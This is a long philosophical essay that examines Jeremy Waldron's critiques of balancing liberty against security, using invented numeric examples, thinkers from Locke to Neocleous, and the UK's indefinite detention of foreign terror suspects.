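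One objection to this example is that an even policy might not reduce the risk as much. If most of the terrorists belong to the minority, police who divided their attention equally might catch fewer of them, and the risk of attack might fall only to 15. Treating people equally can therefore sometimes make a country less safe. But a government that relies on this argument is claiming that the extra safety justifies placing the burden on one group, which is no longer a claim about a single balance.

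The other objection is that both policies produce the same number of victims, and wrongful detention is presumably just as bad for a member of the majority, so it shouldn't matter who the victims are. One answer is that before the year begins, the government can tell every person that the even policy makes him safer, which gives him a reason to accept it, but it can't tell the minority this about the uneven policy. This answer offers little to the 200 people who end up in cells under the even policy, though, and someone who thinks only actual outcomes matter will not accept it.

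A risk of 40 in 100,000 can be serious even though 99.96 percent of the minority would get through the year unhurt. Waldron makes a similar point about terrorism in The New York Review of Books. Responding to commentators who say that an American is about as likely to drown in a bathtub as to die in an attack, he notes that 99.999 percent of Americans survived September 11, and that almost any danger looks negligible when divided by the population of the whole country. The same is true of the minority's danger from the police. At 400 wrongful detentions per 100,000 a year, the police would wrongly detain about one member in twenty-five over a decade, if their mistakes fell at random within the group. Most members would probably know someone who had been detained, and many would be afraid. Waldron counts such fear as a loss of security in itself, so a full matrix would also need columns for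 fear and for how far people can rely on being safe.

### Is security a public good?

One could defend the scale by arguing that security, at least, is the same for everyone. Economists call something a public good if no one can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment of it does not use it up. Waldron quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who gave defence and police protection as standard examples in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A government that stops an invasion also protects people who haven't paid their taxes, and protecting them doesn't make anyone else less safe.

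Waldron finds this "a bit of a cheat". By definition, everyone shares equally in belonging to a nation that its enemies are not attacking, but it doesn't follow that each person is equally safe. He accepts that counterterrorism provides something like a public good when, for example, the police break up a cell that was planning to bomb large targets. Many people become safer at once, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. In the invented case, the fall from 20 to 10 is of this kind.

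But people differ in how exposed they are to a threat. Poor people in Israel may have to travel by bus despite the danger of a bombing. Governments may also protect some people more than others, or guard against some threats and neglect others, and if money is scarce, towns and regions will compete for it. Some methods that protect most people also endanger the rest. If police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, an innocent man who resembles a suspect is in danger from the police too, like the minority in the table.

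Officials also decide which dangers count as matters of security. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) asks how national security differs from the security of "our fellow nationals". Chicago reported 797 murders in 2021. At that rate, four years of murders there would exceed the death toll of September 11. The comparison shows that a matrix covering only terrorism leaves out much of what makes people unsafe. Someone who lives on a dangerous street may lose liberty to make others more secure while gaining little security himself. The comparison doesn't show that a government should move money from counterterrorism to policing in Chicago, because that would depend on how many deaths each could prevent and how bad a future terrorist attack might be.

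Even if security were a perfect public good, the loss of liberty could still fall unequally. If we removed the injuries from the invented case, so that everyone's risk fell from 20 to 10, the police would still wrongly detain 200 people, all from the same twentieth of the population.

### When one person's safety depends on another's

Members of the majority may have self-interested reasons to care how the minority fares. Waldron suggests that if the state makes someone less safe for my sake today, I can't be sure it won't make me less safe for somebody else's sake later. But he acknowledges that a white American who doesn't look or dress like a Muslim can be fairly confident that this will never happen to him. In the invented case, the majority's risk of wrongful detention is zero.

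Waldron answers that such a person still loses something. He used to feel safe because he was an American, and now he feels safe because he is a white American, or one who doesn't look Arab. The Colgate article raises a similar concern about losing an idea of citizenship that covers everyone. This is a real loss for people who care about shared citizenship, but many don't, and those least troubled by harsh treatment of a minority will usually care least. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade the people who most need persuading.

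Cole and Lobel make a more practical argument in *Less Safe, Less Free*, the book that Waldron reviewed. They say that rounding up thousands of people on vague suspicions creates "corrosive distrust" among immigrants, whose help the police need. If that is right, the risk of attack might not fall to 10, or it might fall for a year and then rise again. Waldron, in The New York Review of Books, takes the argument seriously but points out that by September 2007 the United States had gone six years without another successful attack by foreign terrorists, apart perhaps from the anthrax letters of 2001. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that its policies were making an attack more and more likely, but it doesn't disprove the claim, since attacks on that scale are rare under any policy.

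The distributive critique is stronger if it doesn't depend on these connections. The minority in the table would have the same complaint even if the majority's safety never suffered.

### What an uneven burden requires

When a government accepts that its measure will burden one group far more than the rest, critics of balancing often move between three views of what it must do: at least notice the burden, give some special justification for it, or not impose it at all. These views need different amounts of support.

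It is almost impossible to deny that a government must notice who bears the burden of a policy. Two policies can have the same average effects and treat people very differently, so a government that looks only at averages does not know what it is choosing. Even a strict utilitarian should agree, if only because a frightened or resentful minority might affect total welfare later. Finding out how many people the police wrongly detained, and who they were, is difficult in practice because the government that runs the programme usually controls that information. *Who Holds the Balance* (Sagar, 2009) points out that an executive can use state secrecy to obstruct even a review after the fact.

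The claim that an uneven burden needs a special justification goes further, and Waldron supports it with an argument about rights. Rights are supposed to limit how much a society may ask of one person for the sake of others. They could hardly do this if a government could set them aside whenever the others would gain enough. Waldron accepts that a very large increase in danger can be a reason to rethink some rights. But according to the summary of his 2003 essay in Meisels's *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, he thinks supporters of a new balance have to show that their measure would substantially increase people's security. Calming an angry public or showing that the government is doing something isn't enough.

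Cole's point about majorities provides a second reason, which doesn't depend on any theory of rights. Voters have a motive to check that a law is worth having when it burdens everyone. That check is much weaker when the law burdens only a small group, or foreigners who can't vote, so someone else has to do the checking.

In the invented case, a special justification would have to include more than the fall in average risk. The government could try to show that it had no less harmful way to achieve the same reduction in attacks. It could train its police better, and if they caused fewer than 10 injuries per 100,000 members of the minority, the minority would at least be safer than before. It could also compensate the people it had wrongly detained. None of this would make the burden even, but it would give the minority a justification that is missing from the last row of the table.

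The best-known argument that uneven burdens are simply wrong comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Waldron (2010) quotes at length in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*. People often choose some pain now to avoid worse pain later, for instance by going to the dentist. Nozick argues that a society cannot justify making some of its members suffer for the good of all in the same way, because a society is not a person who can gain from its own sacrifice. There are only separate people, and to harm one of them for the good of the rest is just to use him. Waldron adds that John Rawls, Nozick's Harvard colleague and his opponent on most questions, agreed that such trade-offs fail "to take seriously the plurality and distinctness of individuals".

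This is a powerful objection to torturing a prisoner for information, but it seems too strong as a general rule about uneven burdens. A person with a dangerous infectious disease may have to stay in isolation so that others don't catch it, and most people think this is right if he is properly cared for. Every criminal justice system also imprisons a few innocent people, partly for everyone else's safety. Nozick's followers could reply that a court that makes an honest mistake has not used anyone, but the police in the invented case could say the same about their 200 wrongful detentions. Nozick's argument also isn't really an objection to unevenness, because it would count against the even policy too, where the people in the cells are just as separate from the people who benefit.

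Waldron mostly defends the claim about special justification. He thinks torture is always wrong, but he doesn't say this about every measure that burdens a minority. I think the worked case and the arguments above can support the claim about special justification, but not a much stronger one.

### Most laws burden some people more than others

A defender of balancing might say that such unequal effects are common. A new highway brings customers to some restaurants and ruins others on the old road. Even the speed limit affects people less equally than Dworkin suggests, since pedestrians who never drive gain safety without giving up any speed. If every law with unequal effects needed a special justification, governments could do very little.

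Waldron gives the highway example himself in The New York Review of Books and answers that the stakes are much higher in security cases. The restaurant owner loses some income, whereas the detainee loses something that people had previously regarded as a right. This answer works well for detention without trial and for beatings, but less well for measures such as extra questioning at airports or closer monitoring of some neighbourhoods, where people disagree about whether the measure infringes any right.

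Another difference, which Waldron doesn't discuss in the review, is that the burdens of ordinary laws tend to fall on different people at different times. The man whose restaurant closes because of the highway may benefit from a new railway, and if twenty laws each burdened a different twentieth of the population, nobody would have much to complain about. But measures against terrorism are likely to burden the same people repeatedly, because the police choose their targets by features that rarely change, such as religion or nationality. A critic can therefore accept uneven laws in general and still ask for a special justification when the burdens keep falling on the same group.

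### A separate axis for each person

Posner and Vermeule could also try to answer the critique by adding axes to their graph. The security–liberty frontier can be defined mathematically with one liberty axis and one security axis for each person, which would make two million axes for the country in the table. A policy would then be on the frontier if no other policy could increase anyone's liberty or security without reducing somebody's.

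This reply successfully defends the trade-off thesis against the distributive critique, because the thesis remains true by definition however many axes there are. But a list of how much liberty and security each person would have under each policy is the distributive matrix, with one row per person, so anyone who makes this reply has accepted that the single scale leaves out something important.

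The extra axes also make it much harder to call any policy wasteful. On the graph with two axes, rounding up foreigners by nationality was wasteful compared with searching suspects' records under a warrant. With separate axes for each person, neither policy is better for everyone, because a citizen whose records the police would search under the warrant policy has more liberty if the police round up foreigners instead. In a country of a million people, nearly any policy will be better than its alternatives for somebody, so being on this frontier is only a weak reason to favour a policy.

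In the invented case, the uneven policy, the even policy and doing nothing would all be on the frontier. The uneven policy is best for the majority and worst for the minority, while the even policy gives everyone more security and less liberty than doing nothing. To choose among them, a government needs a rule for combining different people's gains and losses. Waldron cites Posner and Vermeule's remarks on maximising an aggregate as an example of how casually people wrote about such trade-offs after 2001. A simple total would give the uneven and even policies the same score. A rule that gave extra weight to whoever is worst off would favour the even policy, under which nobody's risk of death or injury is above 11.5. But anyone who adopts that rule is making a claim about justice and has to defend it as one.

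## The argument from the danger of state power

Suppose the country in the last example adopts the even policy, so no group can complain that it bears the burden for the others. In his 2003 essay, Waldron gives a second reason for caution that would still apply. When people give up a liberty, the state gains a power, and it may use that power for another purpose.

In a passage that *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* quotes, Waldron says that people defend civil liberties partly because they value certain freedoms and partly out of "suspicion of power", since states seldom use a power only for the purpose it was given for. So even someone who never says anything private on the phone has a reason to care about wiretaps.

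### From a lost liberty to a new danger

The argument assumes that removing a liberty gives the state a power. This is true almost by definition for protections against officials. If a suspect loses the right to a hearing, the police gain the power to hold him without one. The connection is weaker for freedoms of action. A ban on carrying knives lets the police search and fine people, but how much power they gain depends on how broadly the legislature words the ban. Wittes also questions the common view that every increase in the government's surveillance powers reduces liberty. So the argument applies best to detention, searches and wiretaps, and hardly at all to stronger cockpit doors, because a government can't use them against its critics.

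A government that can detain or watch people for security reasons can usually do so just as well for other purposes. Equipment that picks up terrorists' calls can also pick up those of journalists and opposition leaders. A law can restrict the purpose, but this helps less if the purpose is vague. In 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected the Nixon administration's claim that it could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant. Waldron quotes the Court's remark about the "inherent vagueness of the domestic security concept" and the temptation to use such surveillance "to oversee political dissent". The officials who first receive a power may not feel this temptation, but their successors, who are not yet known, might.

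The state might use such a power in ways that endanger people's safety. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to value liberty above security. The argument is that a measure can reduce one danger and increase another, and that both count in assessing its effect on security. Even Hobbes's definition of security allows for this, because it depends on the sovereign's power to deter violence, and people can't rely on that power to deter violence by the sovereign.

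The invented case shows how the two dangers combine. Under the even policy, everyone's yearly risk of death or injury falls from 20 in 100,000 to 11.5. Suppose that in some years the government uses its new powers against its political opponents, and its agents kill or injure 500 in every 100,000 people. Nobody knows beforehand which party will be in opposition, so everybody runs the same risk. A 1 percent chance of such a year adds 5 to the yearly risk, bringing it to 16.5, which is still below the original 20. A 3 percent chance adds 15, bringing it to 26.5, which is above the original. The policy makes people safer only if the chance is below 1.7 percent, or about one year in sixty.

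This assumes that the power lasts only as long as the threat. Suppose instead that the chance of abuse is 1 percent, and that the terrorists give up after ten years but the police keep their powers. For those ten years the policy reduces everyone's risk by 3.5 a year. Afterwards there are no attacks to prevent, and the policy adds 6.5 a year (5 from possible abuse and 1.5 from police mistakes). In less than six more years, the added risk would outweigh the earlier reduction. Whether real governments keep such powers that long is a historical question.

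### Locke, Madison and Shklar

The English philosopher John Locke made a similar argument against absolute monarchy in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Defenders of absolute rule said that people needed a master to stop them from harming one another. Locke replied that nobody is so foolish as to guard against polecats and foxes and then think it safe to be eaten by lions. He also thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands a hundred thousand others than of a hundred thousand separate men, because the commander is far stronger and may have no better intentions.

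This argument is strong against a monarch who answers to nobody, but weaker against an elected government that asks for one more power and still faces courts and voters. Locke himself allowed rulers a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without the authority of the law, and sometimes against it.

James Madison, who helped write the American Constitution, worried about elected governments too. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), he defines a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest conflicts with the rights of others or the good of the whole. If a faction is a majority, elections will put it in office. Madison therefore thought it unwise to design a government that depends on good rulers, since "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". According to *Civil Liberties in an Era of Mass Terrorism*, Madison wanted citizens to distrust their government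 and limit its power, whereas the American government after 2001 asked them to trust it.

Madison also saw how foreign threats could help a faction. In May 1798, when the United States was close to war with France, he wrote to Thomas Jefferson that the loss of liberty at home was perhaps always due to "provisions against danger, real or pretended, from abroad". Two months later Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government.

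Waldron's version follows Judith Shklar, a Harvard political theorist who had fled Latvia as a girl. In "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), Shklar starts from cruelty, which she considers the worst thing people do to each other, and from the fear it creates. She assumes that some officials will behave lawlessly and brutally most of the time unless someone stops them, and she thinks the first task of liberal institutions is to stop them. Scholars disagree about how to read her, and Hall's *Complacent and Conservative?* sets out to correct several recent misreadings.

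Waldron cites her again in his introduction to *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, where he argues that torture "metastasizes". He thinks a state that permits it for one purpose comes to rule by fear and brutality, which affects how it does everything else. One *Book Review* of that volume adds that people defer more to their leaders when they are afraid. If that is right, frightened people give their leaders more power and are less likely to examine how else it could be used.

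### Power that nobody misuses

Waldron's argument is about what a ruler might do. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a ruler's power can take away freedom even if she never uses it. He revives the view of freedom held by Hobbes's republican opponents and calls it freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, meaning nothing forces him to take her interests and opinions into account.

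Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats the slave and lets him go where he likes, so on Hobbes's account the slave is free to that extent. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree, because he can go where he likes only as long as the master allows it, and he has reason to keep the master in a good mood.

The two versions differ on a benevolent ruler whom nobody can check. Suppose a president may detain anyone without giving a reason but is so good that she will never misuse this power. On the version about danger, the chance of abuse is zero, so the policy in the invented case leaves everyone's risk at 11.5 and there is nothing more to object to. On Pettit's version, every citizen lost some freedom when the president received this power, because they are at her mercy.

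The two views can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a parliament lets the police search many homes, but independent judges review each search and anyone can challenge the law. Pettit would say that the searches limit what people can do but don't dominate them, as long as the public really controls the searches. Someone who counts only dangers would ask how often the police injure people or search the wrong house, and might prefer the good president.

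Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, objects to Pettit with a story about a giant. The giant could easily subdue a nearby village, but he hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the villagers are hardly less free because of him, since he will almost certainly leave them alone. This is a good objection to the claim that the mere ability to interfere always takes away freedom. It is less convincing about the president, because her citizens, unlike the villagers, deal with her government all the time, and some of them will be careful about what they say.

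In practice the two versions mostly agree, since nobody can be certain that a president will never misuse a power, and even a perfect president leaves office. Locke quotes a saying that good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because their successors treat what they did as a precedent. But the two versions recommend different remedies. Choosing officials more carefully would reduce the danger of abuse, which would at least partly satisfy someone who follows Waldron, but Pettit would still want somebody to be able to stop those officials.

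### Weak governments and exaggerated fears

People who live under a weak government are not safe either. They face gangs, warlords and vengeful neighbours, who together can be as deadly as a powerful state. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, draws on the philosopher Henry Shue to examine the possibility that nobody can enjoy any rights without security. If so, a country that accepts more danger for the sake of its rights may end up with neither security nor rights.

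In "Safety and security", Waldron replies that security doesn't deserve absolute priority just because rights depend on it. If people want security for the sake of their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. This is a good reply to the view that security must always come first, but it doesn't show that limiting the state's power makes people safer.

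None of the writers above wanted a weak state. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then control itself. Shklar did not hope for an end to coercive government, and Pettit wants the state to be strong enough to stop employers and husbands from dominating people. Failed states show that a government can have too little power, but not that the United States had too little in 2001, when it already had a large army and police force and was deciding whether to add to their powers.

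Critics of the argument can also reply, as Vermeule does when he writes of libertarian panics, that people exaggerate the danger of abuse. Sagar reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that people overestimate dangers that are easy to picture and don't ask how likely the worst case is. Sunstein was writing about external threats, but a police state is easy to picture too, especially for readers of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. So it is fair to ask opponents of a new power how likely its abuse is. In the invented case, whether the policy makes people safer depends on whether the chance of abuse is 1 percent or 3 percent.

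Sunstein's own proposals would not please a strong defender of executive power, though. He wants governments to use cost–benefit analysis more systematically, but he also wants courts to require legislative approval for any measure that restricts liberty. He wants courts to treat liberties as valuable partly because they protect people from an overbearing state.

### Refusing a power or guarding it

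The argument from the danger of state power can't by itself show that a particular power is too dangerous to grant, because officials could abuse any power. Police officers can abuse the power that lets them arrest murderers, and tax inspectors can harass the government's enemies, but few people want to abolish either job.

Madison accepted in the forty-first *Federalist* paper that any power to do good involves some discretion, which somebody may misuse. He therefore thought people should ask whether a proposed power is necessary and, if it is, guard against its misuse as well as they can. On this view, the argument is more useful for deciding how to grant a power than whether to grant it.

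Sagar describes safeguards of this kind that the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed. A legislature would need larger and larger majorities to keep emergency powers in force. The state would have to compensate innocent people it detained, and treat detainees decently while the normal protections of criminal law were suspended. In the invented case, safeguards that reduced the chance of abuse from 3 percent to 1 percent would turn a harmful policy into a useful one, provided they didn't also stop the police from preventing attacks.

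Waldron thinks no safeguard would be enough for some powers. He points out that lawmakers long ago made certain rights absolute because they expected people to be tempted to reconsider them when panicked or angry. This is a reason to settle some limits in calm times, but it doesn't show which rights should be absolute. His case for an absolute ban on torture relies on its wrongness and on his claim that it spreads through the state. That last claim is factual, and a general suspicion of power can't establish it.

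### What evidence would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Resolving that part would require knowing how often governments with similar powers have used them for other ends, how much harm this did, and how far courts and legislatures reduced it. It would also require knowing how many attacks the powers prevented and how many people died where governments lacked them.

A few years without abuse are weak evidence that a policy is safe. If the chance of abuse is 1 percent a year and the years are independent, a country has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without any. At 3 percent a year, the chance is still about 74 percent. One country's record over a decade therefore does little to distinguish a policy that makes people safer from one that doesn't, and a useful comparison would have to cover many countries over a long time.

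Secrecy makes the comparison harder. Sagar imagines a country called Peacestan, whose government wants a curfew because it says that neighbouring Warstan is about to invade. When citizens ask how likely an invasion is and whether a curfew is necessary, the government answers that it can't tell them without exposing its sources. Only the executive can have an informed opinion about the curfew, because it decides what to publish. If citizens suspect that it exaggerated the threat for its own ends, they can't check without documents that only the executive can release.

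Because secrecy can hide abuses of state power, the known cases are a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. But secrecy can also hide plots that officials prevented, so it doesn't justify assuming the worst.

These records would not settle the dispute with Pettit. He could accept that a president had behaved perfectly for thirty years and still ask who could have stopped her. Answering him would require evidence about whether judges, legislators or voters could really have refused her or reversed what she did. It would also help to know whether people had kept quiet because they feared she might be listening. That would matter to Waldron too, since he counts fear as a loss of security.

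## Views that reject a balance between liberty and security

Someone who accepts both of Waldron's objections can still compare liberty with security, as long as she counts each group's share separately and includes the danger that officials will abuse their powers. Other critics think the comparison itself is a mistake, for different reasons. Some put safety first, some refuse to weigh rights at all, and some think liberty and security mostly support each other. The Marxist theorist Mark Neocleous thinks the supposed contest between them is a liberal myth.

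### Safety as a condition of liberty

Meisels noticed that terrorism had led people to take unusual political positions. Libertarians who opposed government intervention everywhere else wanted more of it in security, while many left-liberals didn't want to give the state any more power. She agrees with Waldron that liberty and security shouldn't be pictured as weights on a scale. In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* she proposes a social contract instead, an imagined agreement in which people decide what powers to give a government. She says that on the classical view, people make this agreement to be safe. Safety is therefore a precondition of liberty, so it makes no sense to weigh liberty against it.

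Meisels is clearly right about extreme cases, since a person who may be shot whenever she leaves the house gets little from a legal right to travel. But she also says that safety and liberty are both matters of degree. If so, liberty requires only some amount of safety. Most Americans in 2005 could travel, worship and vote despite the risk of terrorism, so they presumably had that amount already. A measure that reduced a small risk further would not have given them a precondition of liberty that they lacked, and judging it would have required comparing its benefits with the liberty lost. Meisels herself ends by discussing which changes to civil liberties are acceptable.

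The argument also depends on whose social contract one has in mind. Włoch (2015), in *Dwa modele relacji wolności i bezpieczeństwa* ("Two Models of the Relation between Liberty and Security"), contrasts Hobbes, who gives primacy to security, with Locke, who gives it to individual rights. People who make Locke's contract want their liberties protected as well as their lives, so they would not think a government had kept its side if it protected only their lives.

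Henry Shue makes a similar claim about rights in *Security and Subsistence*, a chapter of his book *Basic Rights* (1980). He argues that everyone has a basic right not to be murdered, tortured, raped or assaulted, meaning that people can't enjoy any other right without it. According to Waldron's *Security As A Basic Right*, people who wanted to cut back civil liberties after 2001 said almost the same thing. When critics complained that a measure violated human rights, its supporters answered that every right depends on security, so people must give up some rights in order to have any.

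Shue's argument is awkward for them to rely on. His list of violations of physical security includes torture and assault, which both interrogators and terrorists can commit. He also thought people have basic rights to adequate food, clean water and clean air, just as they do to physical security, and he counted some liberties as basic too. These rights can't all have absolute priority over one another.

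Some philosophers doubt that any right is basic in Shue's sense. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, reports that Thomas Pogge offered a counterexample. Counterexamples aren't hard to think of. A man who lives in a violent district and may well be attacked on his way home can still vote and practise his religion.

Waldron supposes for the sake of argument that rights depend on security, but he denies that security must therefore come first. He argues that a necessary condition is worth supplying only if there is a real chance of supplying the others too. He would have to start astronaut training now to visit the moon, but he has no reason to start because he isn't going anyway. By the same reasoning, a government that will never let people use their rights can't defend a security measure as a step towards those rights. His main reply, as noted above, is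 that it would be perverse to spend everything on security and nothing on rights.

An invented example shows that this holds even if the dependence is complete. Suppose a government divides ten units of effort between keeping people safe and upholding their rights, for instance by paying for courts and defence lawyers. The benefit that people get from their rights is the number of units put into safety multiplied by the number put into rights. Safety is necessary, because the benefit is zero if the government puts nothing into it, but the benefit is also zero if all ten units go to safety. The benefit is highest, at 25, when the government puts five units into each. A government that puts eight units into safety would increase the benefit from 16 to 21 by moving one of them to rights.

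Waldron concludes that people need "some balance" between securing a value and enjoying it. So he defeats the claim that security always comes first by bringing back a kind of balancing.

Security may also depend on other values. A chapter in *Democracy and Homeland Security* argues that justice, which it takes to include mutual respect and public ways of resolving conflicts, is necessary for lasting peace and security. If Shue and this chapter are both right, giving priority to necessary conditions would put security ahead of people's rights to just treatment and also put justice ahead of security.

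### Rights that nobody may weigh

Dworkin and Nozick both deny that a large enough gain in security can outweigh a right. Dworkin calls rights trumps because a right defeats the argument that violating it would make society better off overall, just as the lowest trump in a card game beats the highest card of any other suit. Nozick calls rights side constraints, meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. If the right not to be killed is a side constraint, police whose goal is to have as few murders as possible may not kill one innocent person, even to prevent five murders.

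Both ideas explain how a right can protect someone when he needs it most, which is when many other people would gain from ignoring it. But the people a bomb would kill also have rights. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* summarizes Waldron's 2003 essay as saying that even philosophers of this kind let a right give way in very special circumstances, mainly to protect the rights of others.

Suppose the police hold ten suspects and have good reason to think that one of them, they don't know which, will murder five strangers if released. The strangers' right to live is at stake, not just general welfare, so the nine innocent men's right to go home can't simply trump it. Whoever decides has to ask how bad each violation would be, how likely it is and how many people would suffer it, which is a kind of weighing. Macdonald notes that people often defend balancing by saying that potential victims also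 have rights, but he thinks this only raises the problem of how to resolve conflicts of rights, which talk of balancing does little to solve.

Someone who believes in strict side constraints can avoid weighing liberty against security here, because the constraints on the police apply only to what the police do. If the police release all ten men and one of them kills, the killer has violated the victims' rights, not the police. This position is consistent, but it becomes harder to accept as the number of victims grows. Nozick left open whether side constraints would still hold if obeying them led to a catastrophe.

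Another way to avoid weighing is to define the right to security narrowly, so that it seldom conflicts with other rights. *The right to security*, a 2015 chapter, traces this right from Hobbes and Locke to Shue and raises concerns about some versions of it. If people had a right to be as safe as possible, nearly every dispute about police powers would be a conflict of rights. The Oxford political theorist David Miller wants an account of human rights in which such conflicts are the exception. A right not to be attacked, together with a claim to reasonable police protection, comes closer to meeting that aim. But people will still have to weigh benefits and drawbacks to decide how much protection is reasonable.

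International law exempts only some rights from being weighed against security. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend certain rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires and without discriminating solely on grounds such as race or religion. States can suspend the right not to be detained arbitrarily, but never the ban on torture. Waldron, who quotes these provisions, complains that philosophers brought weighing back even for torture by imagining cases in which torturing one person would prevent the torture of others.

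### Goods that depend on each other

Wittes thinks liberty and security usually need each other, though each can also threaten the other. He calls this relationship a "hostile symbiosis", a phrase he takes from an old source in evolutionary biology.

Wittes applies this mainly to surveillance. If thieves rob people in a market every evening, shoppers stop going there, and a police patrol gives them back the freedom to shop and meet. He thinks governments can do something similar for online platforms that people use for business, leisure and communication. Even strong surveillance powers could increase liberty if they made such a platform safe to use.

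But two goods can depend on each other and still conflict. In the example with ten units of effort, safety and rights are worthless without each other, yet every unit the government adds to one must come from the other. Vermeule makes much the same reply to critics who define security as part of liberty. Wittes accepts that too much of either good can threaten the other, but we can't tell from the idea of symbiosis when a power has become excessive. We would have to compare what the power adds with what it takes away.

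Wittes himself notes how easily people return to the idea of a balance after rejecting it. In his 2009 inaugural address, Barack Obama rejected "as false the choice between our safety and our ideals". Four months later he described two extremes, those who would almost never put national security above transparency and those who thought anything was allowed, and placed himself between them.

Macdonald rejects both the scale and the trade-off. He treats them as separate pictures because weight can be added to one pan of a real scale without taking any from the other. To test the scale, he assumes that an attack has left it tipped towards liberty, then goes through all nine combinations in which a measure could increase, reduce or not affect liberty and security. Liberty and security don't compete in seven of the combinations, so common sense is enough to find the answer, but the scale gives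 that answer in only two of those seven. For example, a measure that increased liberty without affecting security would tip the scale further, so a government that wanted a level scale would have to reject it.

Macdonald argues against the trade-off, claiming that governments often miss chances to improve security without reducing liberty. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and 95 percent of them were not inspected. Inspecting more would have required money and staff but would hardly have reduced civil liberties. Like Cole's forty-one measures, this example suggests that the government was below the security–liberty frontier.

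Macdonald also says that both pictures leave out several things a government needs to know. One is a measure's net effect on security. A measure might prevent some attacks but also make immigrants less willing to help the police, or provoke more people into joining the terrorists. If these effects outweigh the attacks it prevents, people give up liberty and become less safe.

The pictures leave out what else the government could do with its money. After September 11 the FBI moved 67 percent of the agents working on criminal investigations to counterterrorism, and some police chiefs partly blamed such shifts for a rise in violent crime in 2005. The pictures also omit ways to reduce fear without making anyone physically safer. Macdonald thinks frightened people get less benefit from the safety they have, and that publicising a new terrorism law can make this worse by reminding them of the last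 attack. He quotes Sunstein's suggestion that officials may do best to talk about something else and let time pass.

Posner and Vermeule could accept much of this. They could define security on their graph as a policy's net effect on safety, and draw a separate frontier for each budget. Macdonald's questions would help a government far more than the balance metaphor would. But they include no rule for deciding whether to adopt a measure that makes people safer, has no good alternative and reduces liberty.

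### Neocleous's critique of liberalism

Neocleous (2007), in *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance*, argues that the balance between liberty and security is a liberal myth. He thinks it hides that liberalism's most important concept is security, not liberty. If he is right, liberals are badly placed to resist demands for more security, because their own tradition already puts security first.

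Neocleous presents much of the historical evidence in *Against security* (2000). Montesquieu wrote that political liberty consists in security, or at least in people's opinion that they are secure. Bentham called liberty a branch of security, and John Stuart Mill called security "the most vital of all interests". Neocleous argues that liberals wanted above all to secure private property. In his view, a society based on private property always contains poor people, and property owners fear that some of them will become a threat.

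The main example in *Against security* is Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote about policing around 1800. Colquhoun distinguished poverty, the condition of everyone who has to work to live, from indigence, the condition of people who can't support themselves at all. He thought only indigence was a problem, and he wanted police to prevent the poor from falling into it. Police in this older sense included street lighting, public health and poor relief. Neocleous takes the connection between police and security from Marx, who in 1843 called security "the supreme social concept of civil society" and "the concept of the police" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking, 2020).

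According to Celik (2023), Neocleous's rejection of balance is part of a wider Marxist theory of the state. Neocleous thinks the state helped to create the private sphere and continues to regulate it, whereas the image of a balance implies that private liberty exists first and the state then takes some of it away. He also warns against calling poverty or pollution a security problem, because he thinks this removes the issue from ordinary politics. Other critics of balancing mostly take for granted that an appeal to security often ends an argument, and his account helps to explain why it does.

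But his quotations don't prove as much as he needs, because not all the writers were talking about safety from attack. After defining liberty as security, Montesquieu says that accusations threaten this security more than anything else, and that a citizen's liberty depends mainly on good criminal laws. Someone who puts this kind of security first has a strong reason to oppose detention without trial. Neocleous himself warns in *Securitati perpetuae* (2019) that merging security and insecurity into a single idea leads people to read old texts anachronistically.

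He also relies on Locke, who held that rulers could act outside the law for the public good. But Feldman, in *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism*, argues that Locke kept this power in tension with the law and the people's judgment, which would mean that Locke did not simply put security first.

### Detention without trial

In 2001 the British Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign nationals indefinitely if it suspected them of terrorism. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency but did not accept that it required this power, because the government was dealing with British suspects without detaining them. Macdonald quotes Baroness Hale, who said that if locking up British suspects was unnecessary, "it cannot be necessary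 to lock up the foreigners".

Someone who puts security first would ask whether people could be safe enough without the detentions. The judges' reasoning suggests that they could. But even if they couldn't, the social-contract argument would not easily justify holding the detainee. People are supposed to make the contract for their own safety, and he is in a cell for the safety of others. Hobbes himself thought that nobody can give up the right to resist imprisonment. So a defender of the contract has to ask who bears the burden, unless she says that foreigners were never part of the contract, in which case the government could do almost anything to them.

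Macdonald thinks the government could have increased liberty in this case without reducing security. This goes a little too far, since a power can be unnecessary and still prevent some attacks. But he also quotes the opposition's warning, in the parliamentary debates on the law that replaced the detention power, that the government might create ten unknown terrorists for every known one it confined. If that were even partly true, detention could have made the country less safe. Macdonald and Wittes could both judge whether detention increased safety or liberty by looking only at the country as a whole. But even if it had made most people safer and freer, they would still need to ask Waldron's question about who had borne the burden.

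The new law, passed in 2005, introduced control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts without a trial. The government could impose them on British citizens too, so the law no longer treated foreigners unequally, but it didn't satisfy anyone who thinks nobody should lose their liberty on suspicion alone.

Neocleous would probably say that the government and the judges shared the most important assumption, since both asked what security required. He does ask who bears the burden, but he means the burden that a system protecting property places on the poor. The detainees in this case were foreigners suspected of terrorism, and his critique gives a judge no particular reason to release them.

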